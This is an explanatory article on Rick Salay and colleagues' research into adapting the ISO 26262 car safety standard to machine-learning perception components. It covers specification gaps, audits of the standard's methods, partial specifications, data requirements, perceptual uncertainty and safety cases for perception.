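# Rick Salay on Adapting Car Safety Standards to Machine Learning

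## How ISO 26262 makes software safe, and who Rick Salay is

Rick Salay is a systems engineering researcher best known for work at the University of Waterloo in Canada on the safety of machine learning in cars. From 2017 on, Salay argued with the Waterloo professor Krzysztof Czarnecki and other co-authors that ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard for software, does not fit components that learn their behaviour from data. The standard assumes that engineers can write down in full what software must do before they build it. Salay and Czarnecki held that this may be impossible for a component that has to recognise pedestrians, so the standard needs changes before it can cover such components.

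The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has published three documents relevant to the safety of machine learning in cars. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, or protection against harm from malfunctions of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), or protection against harm that occurs without a malfunction, such as when an intact camera misses a car in fog. ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification from 2024, covers safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles.

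*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) and *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) are based on the first edition of ISO 26262, published in 2011. That edition has ten parts, and both papers focus on Part 6, which covers software development. ISO was still drafting ISO 21448 at the time. It published the second edition of ISO 26262 in December 2018, four months after the later paper.

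### One hazard, from analysis to safety case

ISO 26262 defines safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk". To apply this definition, engineers start from hazards, which are events or states of the system that can lead to a crash. One example from Salay and Czarnecki is following another vehicle too closely. A software fault in adaptive cruise control, which holds a set gap to the vehicle in front, could cause this hazard by making the gap too short.

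Before anyone writes code, the engineers carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment. They list hazards such as this one and judge how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and how well the driver could still prevent it. For each hazard they then set a safety goal, a top-level requirement that mitigates it. Here the goal might be that the cruise control never lets the gap fall below a safe minimum. They also grade the goal with an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. They label requirements that need no safety management QM, for "quality management".

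The engineers then refine the goal into functional requirements, then technical ones, and finally separate requirements for hardware and software. In the example, a functional requirement might be that the car detects a wrong distance reading and widens the gap. A technical requirement might assign that check to one control unit, and a software safety requirement might state how quickly the program must react and how much its computed distance may differ from the true one. Each requirement inherits the ASIL of the goal it came from, so an early judgement about traffic and drivers determines how strictly a team must later test a single routine.

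From the software requirements onwards, development follows the V model, named for the shape of its diagram. Down the left side, developers go from safety requirements to software architecture, then to the design of single units, and then to code. Up the right side, they test the units separately, then together, and finally check the embedded software as a whole against the safety requirements. Each design step produces the specification for the next. In verification, developers compare a design with the specification from the step before, using inspections, walkthroughs or automated analysis of the code. In testing, they run the software on cases derived from the requirements. For the cruise control, one case could have the car ahead exactly at the minimum gap, and others just inside and just outside it. Most of these checks require a complete specification of the safety requirements, according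 to *AssuredAI*, a project page from the University of Waterloo laboratory where Salay and Czarnecki worked.

The standard's demands apply only to a component's safety requirements, which are a subset of everything it has to do. Salay and Czarnecki give the example of an object detector that outputs a box around each object and a label for it. If only the box matters for safety, the labelling does not need the same rigour.

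The last product of the lifecycle is the safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. It contains the hazards, the safety goals, the steps by which each goal was refined down to the software, and the results of verification and testing. It also includes arguments that the sets of hazards and requirements are complete enough. An assessor can trace the cruise control's code back, requirement by requirement, to the hazard of driving too close.

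### Rigour in place of a measured error rate

Salay and Czarnecki summarise the standard's approach to software as what they call the safety assurance principle: developers can reduce the remaining risk from software failures to an acceptable level by building the software with adequate rigour. The ASIL determines how much rigour is adequate.

The principle concerns the development process, so Part 6 prescribes, for example, which notations to design in, which checks to run and which kinds of test to write. Ordinary programs have bugs and therefore an error rate, as Salay and Czarnecki point out, but the approach does not depend on measuring it. A team that has followed the process at the right level infers that the rate is low enough. Salay and Czarnecki do not dispute this inference, which they describe as the currently accepted approach in the industry. They want to find out what it would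 take for the same inference to hold for machine learning.

Salay and Czarnecki count 83 methods in Part 6 of ISO 26262, in sixteen categories that run from coding guidelines to system-level tests. A year earlier, Salay and colleagues had counted 75, apparently because they left out the eight coding guidelines. The methods deal with faults in three ways. Best practices, such as following naming conventions and avoiding recursion (routines that call themselves), prevent faults. Verification and testing, which Salay and Czarnecki regard as the "heart and soul" of safety assurance, find faults so that developers can repair them. Fault tolerance keeps the remaining faults from causing failures.

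Part 6 rates each method at each ASIL as highly recommended, recommended, or having no recommendation for or against it. Salay and colleagues reproduce the ratings for error handling, which become more demanding as the risk rises.

| Error-handling mechanism | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static recovery mechanism | recommended | recommended | recommended | recommended |
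| Graceful degradation | recommended | recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended |
| Independent parallel redundancy | no recommendation | no recommendation | recommended | highly recommended |
| Correcting codes for data | recommended | recommended | recommended | recommended |

Static recovery includes returning to an earlier sound state or repeating the failed step. Correcting codes are extra bits stored with the data that let a program restore a damaged value. Graceful degradation means that the software gives up less important functions so that a failure does as little harm as possible. For example, the cruise control might stop holding the driver's chosen speed but still brake for the car ahead. Independent parallel redundancy means that separate paths do the same job at the same time. The paths can run different software, so that one programmer's mistake is less likely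 to affect them all.

Only graceful degradation has the top rating at ASIL C, but redundancy also has it at ASIL D. Salay and colleagues treat the top rating as a requirement in practice. Moving the cruise control from C to D could therefore require the company to write the distance calculation twice.

### Programmed and learned components

ISO wrote Part 6 for software that people program, so Salay and colleagues begin by separating programmed components from learned ones. Developers implement a programmed component in a programming language, either by writing the code themselves or by generating it with a tool. A learned component, called an "ML component" in the papers, is a model whose behaviour comes from training on data. The 2017 definition covers supervised learning, in which the model learns from examples with known answers, unsupervised learning, in which it learns without those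 answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and reward. The 2018 report covers only supervised learning.

The 2017 paper lists four traits of learned components that can affect safety or its assessment. They describe the technology as it stood then.

All trained models are non-transparent to some degree because they encode their knowledge, but people can read some encodings more easily than others. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables and the probabilities that link them. In one built for weather forecasting, each node stands for a familiar concept, such as temperature or type of precipitation. A neural network can't be read this way, and more expressive models are typically harder to interpret. This makes it harder for an assessor to be confident that the model works as its developers intended.

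Learned components also have a residual error rate. A trained model seldom gets everything right even on its test data, so designers of the surrounding system must expect it to fail occasionally. Developers can estimate the error rate from training, but the estimate carries only a statistical guarantee. Even an accurate estimate may differ from the rate drivers experience, because the true error rate is defined over an infinite set of inputs and any car encounters only a finite number of them.

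A machine learning component also depends on a training set, which contains only some of the inputs the component will meet on the road and is not guaranteed to be representative of them. The model may overfit, picking up incidental details of the training examples instead of patterns that hold for all inputs. Dangerous situations are often rare in traffic, so even a representative set may contain few examples of them, although mistakes there would do the most harm.

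Instability under retraining comes from how developers train the more powerful models, including deep neural networks. The training procedure adjusts the model in small steps until no small step improves it further, and it can end at many different points. A second run on the same data may stop at a different one, and a change to the data may shift the end points themselves. Two models that behave much alike can still differ widely inside. This makes models hard to debug and keeps assessors from reusing parts of an earlier safety assessment. Retraining may alter the whole model, whereas a programmer who corrects the cruise control's distance formula changes a few lines and can show a reviewer which ones.

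Some of the four traits distinguish learned components from programs more than others do, since programs also have error rates. In 2018 Salay and Czarnecki argued that learned components conflict with the standard because developers lack a full specification of what the components should do and people cannot easily interpret the trained models.

### Salay's career and papers

Salay came to research from commercial software. After earning a bachelor's and a master's degree in systems design engineering at Waterloo, Salay spent 15 years in product development, ending as chief architect at InSystems Technologies, now part of Oracle, according to Salay's own page, *Rick Salay* (2017). Salay then spent about ten years at the University of Toronto working on software modelling and system safety, and received a doctorate in computer science in 2011. Salay next joined the Waterloo Intelligent Systems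 Engineering Lab, which Czarnecki directs, to work on the safety of perception with deep neural networks.

Salay's papers on machine learning return to two subjects from his work in Toronto, safety cases and formal work with incomplete descriptions. The *Rick Salay* entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists a run of papers from 2011 on with Marsha Chechik, Michalis Famelis and others about partial models, which are software models that explicitly record what the designers have not yet decided. By 2017 Salay was also writing with Sahar Kokaly, Chechik and others about how changes to a car's software affect its safety case.

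Salay's current position is unclear. An undated University of Waterloo profile, *Rick Salay*, gives the title of research associate and mentions five years in the lab. In November 2026, the lab's list of current members, *Contacts*, did not include Salay. As of July 2025, dblp listed no publications by Salay after 2022.

Salay published his main papers on machine learning and car safety between 2017 and 2022, nearly all of them with Czarnecki. He wrote the first, *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, with Czarnecki and Rodrigo Queiroz. It identifies five areas in which the standard should treat learned components differently from other software. In their 2018 report, Salay and Czarnecki go through all the requirements of Part 6 and propose new ones where they find gaps. That year they also presented a workshop paper in Sweden on how to limit a driving system's uncertainty about its surroundings, which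 they posted as *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019).

In 2019 Salay and Czarnecki published *Improving ML Safety with Partial Specifications* and, with Matt Angus, *A Safety Analysis Method for Perceptual Components in Automated Driving*. The two published *PURSS* in 2020 with Maria Soledad Elli, Ignacio Alvarez, Sean Sedwards and Jack Weast. *PURSS* connects perceptual uncertainty with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal model of safe driving. Salay also worked with Boyue Caroline Hu, Chechik, Czarnecki and others on two papers, from 2020 and 2022, that derive requirements for machine vision from how well people see.

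Nine people developed the safety case for perception in *The missing link* (2021). They were Salay, Czarnecki, four other researchers from Waterloo (Vahdat Abdelzad, Chengjie Huang, Maximilian Kahn and Van Duong Nguyen) and three engineers from the Japanese car-parts maker DENSO (Hiroshi Kuwajima, Hirotoshi Yasuoka and Toshihiro Nakae). The same nine published a journal version, *The Missing Link* (2022). That year Salay and Czarnecki also published *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture* (2022), which turned from the standard to the component itself. They argued that deep neural networks need a fundamentally different approach to overcome their known weaknesses, and they based theirs on dual-process theories of human thought, which separate quick intuition from slow reasoning.

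## The argument that learned components have no full specification

Salay's argument for changing ISO 26262 starts from the V model, which works only if developers can completely specify what a component must do. They cannot do this for a component that recognises pedestrians, because nobody has a complete rule for what counts as a pedestrian, and a finite training set does not provide one. Developers therefore have no complete specification to verify the trained component against, and the safety case can no longer link the component's behaviour to the hazards.

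The first two premises came from industry. In *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* (2012), Spanfelner, Richter and four other engineers from the testing company TÜV SÜD and the parts maker Bosch examined systems that react to surrounding traffic. They used vehicles and obstacles as examples, and also recognised that sample data can only partly specify such a system. Salay and co-authors added the example of a pedestrian, a count of how much of the standard fails, and a set of repairs.

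### Testing the premises

Spanfelner and colleagues describe the V model as a chain of refinements. For example, engineers might refine the safety goal of preventing unintended emergency braking into a requirement not to brake when the car detects no obstacle, and then into terms that a program can compute. Each refinement relies on a model of the world. For anti-lock brakes, that model comes from physics, but for object recognition engineers have only samples, such as thousands of hours of classified driving video. They complete the model late, by tuning or training the system. Reviews and module tests can then show that the learning algorithm runs correctly, or that each untrained neuron in a network works as designed, but not that the resulting system meets the safety goal.

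Even a complete specification does not guarantee safety. Spanfelner and colleagues cite a 2009 German court case about an airbag that opened when the car hit a pothole. The designers had defined an accident as a certain acceleration, and the pothole produced it, so the airbag opened as specified although there had been no accident. Spanfelner and colleagues concluded that the industry should accept some residual risk from imperfect models and estimate it with statistical tests, as it already does for random hardware failures. Salay and Czarnecki stayed closer to the standard's approach to software. They hold that every failure on a known test case is serious at every ASIL, because developers can in principle remove all software errors on known inputs.

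Salay and colleagues raise an objection to their own argument. "Identify pedestrians" is abstract, but it is a complete high-level requirement, and engineers can trace it to the hazard of hitting someone. They can also write careful requirements for the data and check the data against them. This objection holds for the upper part of the V, where an assessor can see why the car has a pedestrian detector and what harm follows if it fails. But engineers cannot write the next level down, which would have to state which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. It is therefore too strong to say that learned components have no specification. Engineers lack the detailed level they would need to verify a design, but people can still judge single images, so the component can be tested on labelled examples. Dietterich, a machine learning researcher at Oregon State University, similarly says in his talk *Can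 We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (2025) that engineers have no explicit specification of correctness but can detect bad behaviour.

As evidence for the second premise, Salay and co-authors cite a 2006 psychology paper by Rouder and Ratcliff on how people form categories. They infer that rules only partly capture human categories and that examples must cover the rest. This supports the claim that no one can write down the everyday concept of a pedestrian, but it does not show that a safety requirement must use that concept. Salay and Czarnecki use this gap in their rule on when to program.

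As for the training set, a specification covers a potentially infinite set of inputs, while a training set lists finitely many. Agreement with the training set is also weak evidence, because the training procedure produces that agreement. Dietterich proposes a partial remedy. Engineers would collect data deliberately to cover the relevant cases, then check how the trained function f behaves between two neighbouring examples, x₁ and x₂. They would search for the mixing weight α, between 0 and 1, that maximises

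f(αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂) − [αf(x₁) + (1 − α)f(x₂)].

A small maximum means the function stays close to a straight line between the examples. If the maximum is large, the engineers get the correct answer for the point where it occurs, add it to the data and retrain. The check covers infinitely many inputs, unlike a list of examples. However, a blend of two photographs is rarely a possible scene, so the method has to interpolate between descriptions of scenes. Dietterich also warns that the available algorithms may not scale.

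### Two audits of the standard

Salay and co-authors twice tried to measure how much of Part 6 still applies to learned components. In 2017 they sorted its 34 techniques for single software units into those that work unchanged for a learned component, those that need adapting, and those that do not apply. Analysing boundary values works unchanged because it treats the component as a black box. Fault injection, in which testers break links in a neural network or change its weights at random, also works unchanged. A walk-through, in which reviewers follow the logic step by step, needs adapting. The rule against using a variable name twice does not apply because it has no counterpart in a trained model.

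About 40% of the techniques did not apply. We can infer little about missing specifications from this figure, because these techniques are tied to program code. The authors note that the same bias makes it hard to accept programs in functional or logic languages. They proposed rewriting these requirements in terms of their intent. For example, instead of a rule about variable names, the standard would call for accepted ways of making an implementation clear.

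The 2018 audit addressed the specification argument more directly. Salay and Czarnecki took the verification and testing methods, roughly half of the 83 in Part 6, and asked which would remain usable under two conditions. In one, developers have no specification but can interpret the implementation. In the other, they have a specification but cannot interpret the implementation. For each ASIL a, they computed

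S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a),

where both sums run over all methods m of one type. R is 2 for a highly recommended method and 1 for a recommended one. C is 1 if the method still applies under the condition and 0 if it does not. The following example is invented and shows four testing methods at one ASIL.

| Invented testing method | R | C without a specification | C · R |
|---|---|---|---|
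| Test against each requirement | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Test of the interfaces | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Test of memory use | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Test with injected faults | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | | 4 |

The score is 4/6, or 0.67. Three of the four methods remain, but the score is below 0.75 because the fourth has double weight. Salay and Czarnecki averaged the scores over the four ASILs, whose scores differed very little.

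| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, interpretable implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Specification, uninterpretable implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

Without a specification, developers lose about half of the verification methods and about half of the testing methods. Without interpretability, they lose three quarters of the verification methods but almost none of the testing methods. The exact figures depend on the authors' choice to count "highly recommended" twice as much as "recommended", and on their judgement of whether each method still applies. C has no middle value for methods that need adapting, although the 2017 audit put such techniques in a separate category. The table leaves out components with both problems, such as a neural pedestrian detector. A method is usable for these only if it still applies despite both problems, so the combined scores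 could be at most 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing.

Salay and Czarnecki treat the lack of interpretability as a separate obstacle. People cannot inspect a network they do not understand, and they may struggle to interpret the results of automated analysis. If they could follow its reasoning, they could spot bad logic even without a specification, because everyone is an expert at recognising pedestrians. The report therefore proposes that developers choose the most interpretable type of model that can do the job, justify any other choice in the safety case, and check why each test passed or failed. Explanations count as evidence only if they describe the model's actual reasoning, which excludes those from a system trained to produce the justification a person might give.

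This obstacle remains, although the technology has changed since 2018. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) lists lack of explainability among the limitations of neural networks used for driving perception, along with poor performance on data unlike the training set. It attributes the networks' lack of explainability partly to poor documentation and tools, which developers can improve, and partly to their statistical nature.

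### The strongest partial specification

Instead of demanding a complete specification, Salay and Czarnecki propose that developers write requirements for the data set and define the "strongest partial" specification of each safety requirement. A partial specification is a constraint in a formal language that every pair of input and output must satisfy. The strongest one leaves as little as possible for machine learning to define.

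Such a constraint can be written as a precondition and a postcondition. If an input I to a function F satisfies the precondition, then I and F(I) together must satisfy the postcondition. A complete specification allows exactly one output for each legal input, while a partial one allows one or more.

When a detector outputs only yes or no, developers can use sufficient and necessary conditions. The detector must output yes for any input that meets a sufficient condition. Salay and Czarnecki's example for pedestrians is a standing object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, all properly connected. This condition is not necessary, since a pedestrian may sit in a wheelchair, lack an arm or have their head hidden behind something. Any input that gets a yes must meet every necessary condition, such as the object being less than 8 feet tall. This height limit is not sufficient, because most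 objects under 8 feet are not pedestrians.

The two conditions catch different errors. The height limit can expose a false alarm, such as a "pedestrian" 10 feet tall. Only the sufficient condition can expose a missed pedestrian, which is usually the more dangerous error. Neither condition is strictly true, and the authors add "with high likelihood" to both. A shop mannequin has all the required limbs but is not a pedestrian. The authors mention mannequins when they suggest constraints from context, such as that a pedestrian cannot be in a shop window. The height limit was 9 feet in the 2017 paper, so even the simpler rule involves a judgement.

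The sufficient condition also has what Salay and Czarnecki call a grounding problem. It defines a pedestrian in terms of legs, arms, a torso and a head, but a leg is no easier to specify in pixels than a pedestrian. They suggest a specification language closer to the image, such as a wire-frame body whose parts can move. A deformable part model works this way, and people can inspect it. But developers train it partly from examples, so some of the specification is learned.

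Invariants avoid part of this difficulty. An invariant is a change to the input that must leave the output the same: F(g(I)) = F(I). If a detector finds a pedestrian in an image, it should still find one after the picture shifts one pixel to the right. Engineers can check this without defining a leg. An equivariant, which is more general, pairs a change g to the input with a change g′ to the output, so that F(g(I)) = g′(F(I)). For instance, if a program lowers the resolution of an image, rotating the input should rotate the output by the same angle. Engineers could derive all such rules from a complete specification, so the rules add information only when the specification is partial.

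Salay and Czarnecki find uses for these constraints throughout development. Developers can check data against them, or add snow to images to produce new examples with known labels. They can choose a convolutional network because its structure suits objects that move around the image. During training, they can penalise outputs that break a constraint, and afterwards they can try to prove that the model satisfies it. In the car, a monitor can check each output against the constraints and trigger a safe response when an output breaks one. In 2018, Salay and Czarnecki described the work on training and proof as in its infancy.

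### When to program instead

Salay and Czarnecki also propose that developers decide, before any training begins, whether they can completely specify a safety requirement. If they can, they must program it. Their example of a requirement that needs learning is "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters". They think engineers can precisely specify obstacle detection within the same distance and program it with lidar (laser ranging), radar and signal processing. If one component has both tasks, developers should consider splitting it.

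Developers can sometimes avoid relying on a category they cannot specify, such as "pedestrian", by making the requirement stricter. A car that avoids all obstacles also avoids all pedestrians, so a programmed obstacle detector can protect people while a learned component handles finer distinctions. This fails when safety depends on the distinction, as when a car cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles and has to identify which one is a person.

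A programmed check can also serve as a fallback. For example, when the learned detector reports a pedestrian with low confidence, the car could apply a cruder rule that treats the object as a pedestrian if it is less than 8 feet tall. Salay and Czarnecki concede that applying this rule to every object would be unrealistic. The fallback also depends on the detector reporting low confidence when it is wrong, and they note elsewhere that one common measure of confidence becomes less reliable for rare inputs.

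Spanfelner and colleagues give reasons to doubt that obstacles are so easy to specify. In their example of a radar-based emergency brake, the sensor may mistake a drinks can or a manhole cover for a car. They argue that a different sensor might solve this case but not the general problem. Braking when in doubt is not always safe either, since needless emergency braking can cause a rear-end collision. The rule works best where a false alarm does little harm, as at low speed, and where developers can define an obstacle by what the sensor measures. It also requires an architecture with separate components, which is one reason Salay and colleagues advised against end-to-end learning.

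### Requirements derived from human eyesight

Invariants raise the question of how much change a detector should tolerate. A little snow should not affect detection, but enough snow hides a pedestrian from anyone. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, set the limit by experiment. Their principle is that if a change to an image does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the machine's.

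The researchers first needed a common scale for different kinds of image change. They defined visual change as one minus the score from an existing measure of image quality that approximates human perception. Changes that people cannot see, or that improve the picture, count as zero. They used a checklist of computer vision hazards to help choose eight changes, including frost, defocus blur, contrast and image noise.

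About 2,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose whether it showed a car. For the main set of photographs, the researchers made 1,000 pairs of original and altered images for each kind of change. Five people judged each image, which gave 80,000 judgements. The researchers then found the level of visual change at which human performance dropped by a statistically significant amount.

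They derived two requirements from these limits. Correctness-preservation requires a model to be at least as accurate on altered images within the human limit as on the originals. Prediction-preservation requires it to keep its original answers as consistently as it does when the change is minimal. On the scale of visual change, the limits were 0.84 and 0.91 for frost, and both were 0.48 for colour jitter.

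None of the 13 image classifiers that the researchers tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, though many came close. Image noise lowered the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used network, by less than half a percentage point. The test also revealed faults that an accuracy benchmark had missed. One model ranked second of seven on the benchmark for JPEG compression but last at keeping its answers unchanged. The researchers pointed out that nobody had trained these models on the full range of image changes that people tolerate.

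The study turns a vague invariant into a requirement that a program can check, but it answers the "unspecifiable" premise only in part. The requirements limit how a model's behaviour may change, but they do not define what a car is. In the paper's small example, a classifier that is right on one third of the original images and one third of the brightened ones passes correctness-preservation. That requirement also relies on human labels, so examples still define the category. Both requirements concern averages over many images, whereas Salay and Czarnecki had defined a partial specification as a constraint on every input. The limits for one kind of image also do not apply to another (on a set of low-resolution pictures, the frost limit for correctness was 0.61), and the participants judged cars rather than pedestrians.

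### Later attempts to specify learned perception

Some later work addresses the grounding problem with a second learned model. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska, Hu and colleagues (2024) let engineers write specifications in terms of human concepts. A model trained on images and their captions supplies the meaning of each concept, and the researchers map the internal representations of the network under test onto that model.

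Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, use reference images instead of words. An encoder turns each image into a vector (a list of numbers), and similar scenes get nearby vectors. A concept such as "near the obstacle" holds when the current camera image is within a set distance of a reference image. In one example, a robot gripper must not yet hold an object, and the distance limit is 0.409. The first three images are within the limit, at 0.327, 0.374 and 0.403. The fourth, in which the gripper has grasped the object, is at 0.427, so the monitor raises an alert.

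Both methods make terms like "leg" checkable in principle, but an assessor then has to trust the model that supplies their meaning, which also lacks a complete specification. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that distances between vectors may not match the distinctions a specification needs, and they call formal specification over learned representations an open challenge.

Another approach is to write a contract that specifies how large an error the rest of the car can tolerate. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) lists such contracts as one of three main ways to verify these systems, along with analysing the network itself and modelling its errors as probabilities. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) also starts from the whole system. Its test case combines a learned pedestrian detector with a programmed braking controller, and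 its safety requirements apply to the two together.

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, apply a contract to adaptive cruise control. For each true state of the car, the contract gives a set of acceptable readings. The set must include every reading that the perception component produces in that state, and the controller must keep the car safe with any reading in the set. On the road the true state is unknown, so the system estimates which states could have produced the current reading and responds to the riskiest of them.

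The researchers tried this in 45 simulated scenarios in which the original system had violated safety. The correction kept the car safe in 33 (73%) of them and added an average of 2.8% to the time needed. Miao and colleagues suggest that the remaining failures occurred because the contract they had learned from data did not cover all the component's real errors. Engineers can derive a tolerable distance error from a hazard without defining what a car is. But to check that a component stays within that limit, they need the true distance to the vehicle ahead. A simulator provides it, but on real roads someone still has to decide what counts as a vehicle.

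## Data requirements, perceptual uncertainty and the safety case for perception

When no rule defines a pedestrian, developers have to rely on labelled examples, so an assessor needs reasons to trust those examples. In their 2018 report, Salay and Czarnecki proposed that developers treat the data set much as they would a specification. Their version of the ISO 26262 rule on software safety requirements includes, alongside the partial specification, data set requirements that state what the training, validation and test data must cover.

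### Data as part of the safety requirements

The data must cover the range of inputs the component will meet, and must include more examples of dangerous inputs than their share of traffic would give, so that the error rate is lowest for those inputs. Salay and Czarnecki write these requirements using methods that the standard already lists for deriving test cases, and apply them to the training data too. Engineers divide the inputs into classes, each containing inputs that the component should handle the same way, then look closely at the boundaries between classes. For a pedestrian detector, they might divide images by light, distance and how much of the person is hidden. They could then require more images of a half-hidden child nearby than of a distant adult in daylight.

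Under three new process requirements, developers must collect a data set (MLDS1), verify that it meets the data set requirements (MLDS2), and analyse and quantify the uncertainty in it (MLDS3). That uncertainty includes random effects, such as sensor noise, and missing knowledge, such as how the training images differ from the test images. If developers later add test cases to exercise parts of the model that the existing ones missed, the new cases must also meet the data set requirements.

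Salay and Czarnecki divide the examples missing from a data set into two kinds. Known unknowns, such as labelled photographs with snow added, resemble the existing examples closely enough for software to derive their labels. Unknown unknowns are all the other missing examples. Developers can find some of them by simulating rare events, generating images that lie near the edge of a category and fool the classifier, or running two different autopilots in one car and recording where they disagree.

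Developers can also argue that every case relevant to safety is very likely either known or a known unknown, and add a detector that triggers an emergency response to inputs unlike the training data. This argument is hard to support because it concerns cases that nobody has listed. In the 2019 slides *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving*, Czarnecki judged that detecting such inputs was still far from useful in practice.

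The report ties the acceptable error rate to the safety requirement and its ASIL, but it gives no method for calculating that rate and does not settle how much coverage is enough. Weighting a test set by risk adds extra dangerous scenes, so the mix of scenes no longer matches the road and the overall error rate is not the rate that drivers will experience. Developers have to measure the error rate separately for each kind of scene and then weight it by how often that kind occurs on the road. The safety case that Salay and others published in 2021 does this.

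### Bounding uncertainty instead of claiming accuracy

Czarnecki and Salay took their account of uncertainty from measurement engineering. ISO's 1995 *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* treats accuracy as a qualitative idea, because the true value of a measured quantity is generally unknowable. An engineer measuring a steel rod can state the range of lengths that the evidence supports, but cannot compare the reading with the true length.

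Czarnecki and Salay apply this to perception. A pedestrian may be standing still while the car's software estimates a walking speed of 0.1 metres per second, and the car cannot check its estimate against the true speed. Perceptual uncertainty is the spread of credible states, given everything known about the sensors, the software and the tests. That knowledge includes a classifier's accuracy on a test set, the quality of the test set and how well it represents the road. A safety requirement limits the uncertainty for each driving situation, depending on the crash risk from a wrong decision. Large potholes, for instance, need a strict limit, while slight roughness in the road affects only comfort.

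They list seven factors that raise or lower perceptual uncertainty when a component learns from labelled data. The table uses an invented example in which a person pushes a bicycle out from behind a parked van at dusk.

| Factor | In the example | How engineers can assess it |
|---|---|---|
| F1: conceptual uncertainty | People disagree on whether someone pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian or a rider | Expert review; rate of disagreement among labellers |
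| F2: coverage of situations in development | The training images show few people with bicycles at dusk | Counts of labelled features; more collection on the road |
| F3: uncertainty in the situation itself | The van hides the person's legs and the light is poor | Tests at different distances, light levels and degrees of occlusion |
| F4: sensor properties | The camera's noise and low resolution blur the outline | Sensitivity studies |
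| F5: labelling uncertainty | A labeller overlooks the person in a similar training image | Comparison of several labellers |
| F6: model uncertainty | The network may have learned to treat any visible wheel as a sign of a rider | Confidence measures while the car drives |
| F7: operational domain uncertainty | The camera has shifted, or local bicycles look unlike those in training | Detection and counting of unfamiliar inputs |

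The factors affect one another. A vague definition of "pedestrian" (F1) leaves developers unsure which scenes to collect (F2) and makes labellers disagree (F5). Gaps in the data leave the model uncertain (F6). If the detector classifies the person with the bicycle with low confidence, a written rule about bicycles may therefore help more than a larger network.

Czarnecki and Salay called the list a first step. Engineers can use it to look for sources of uncertainty, but it has no formula for combining the seven factors into one figure to compare with a safety limit. In the 2019 slides, Czarnecki added that uncertainty has to be assessed for the combined output of all sensors over time, because different facts become certain at different moments. He also concluded that developers could not yet assure machine learning to the level that collision avoidance needs, and saw its role as anticipating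 risks further ahead.

An uncertainty estimate can be used to make the car more careful. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which includes a formula for the safe distance to the car in front. The formula assumes perfect perception. *PURSS* (2020), by Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues in joint work with Intel, replaces each perceived value with a range. If the car in front appears to be travelling at 30 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 1, the range is 29 to 31 at 68% confidence and 28 to 32 at 95%. The car may take only actions that are safe for every value in the range, so a higher confidence level requires a longer gap. This slows the car's progress, and the method works only if the perception component's estimate of its own uncertainty is well calibrated. *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes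 for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty* (Bernhard, Hart and colleagues, 2022) extends the same driving rules by capping the probability that the car keeps too small a safety margin.

### From missed frames to crashes

Safety requirements for a whole car concern crashes, whereas tests of a detector count errors in images. In *The missing link*, Salay and colleagues illustrate this gap with two sample claims from a safety case template by Bloomfield and others. The first is that the car has at most 89 crashes per million miles, and the second is that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template doesn't show how the second figure affects the first.

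Their Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP) supplies the missing steps as a chain of probabilities. The top claim is an upper bound on the chance that a randomly chosen state of the car, meaning a snapshot at one instant, is a crash caused by misperception. Engineers split this bound among hazards. For each hazard, they pair a driving scenario with the sequences of perception errors that could make the car behave dangerously in it. The bound for that hazard is a product:

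crash bound = exposure × misperception rate × crash rate.

Exposure is how often the scenario occurs. The misperception rate is how often a dangerous sequence of errors occurs in the scenario, and the crash rate is how often such a sequence ends in a crash. Engineers then break the misperception rate down by conditions that affect only perception, such as rain or crowding, and trace it back to errors in single frames.

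The product is valid only if the engineers have identified every dangerous sequence of errors. As evidence of this, Salay and colleagues suggest simulation and established analyses such as failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part can fail and the consequences. They mention CFMEA, a specialised version for perception components that Salay, Angus and Czarnecki published in 2019. A separate residual term covers hazards that nobody analysed. Its size could be based on a US catalogue of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, although the catalogue describes crashes by human drivers.

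The test score at the bottom of the chain counts only dangerous errors. If the hazard is hitting the car ahead, a missed cyclist on the pavement does not lower the score. (The preprint's formula says "not in" the set of dangerous errors where it should say "in". As printed, it would give a detector a higher score for missing cars.) When developers retrain the detector, they recalculate these scores and the bounds that depend on them but keep the structure of the argument. This limits how much of the assessment each retraining invalidates.

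### The stopped car

The case study follows one hazard from start to finish. A car with a lidar-based detector approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h, and the detector processes ten frames a second. Braking comfortably from that speed takes at most 55 frames. If the detector misses the stopped car for long enough, the automated driver stops braking and may even accelerate.

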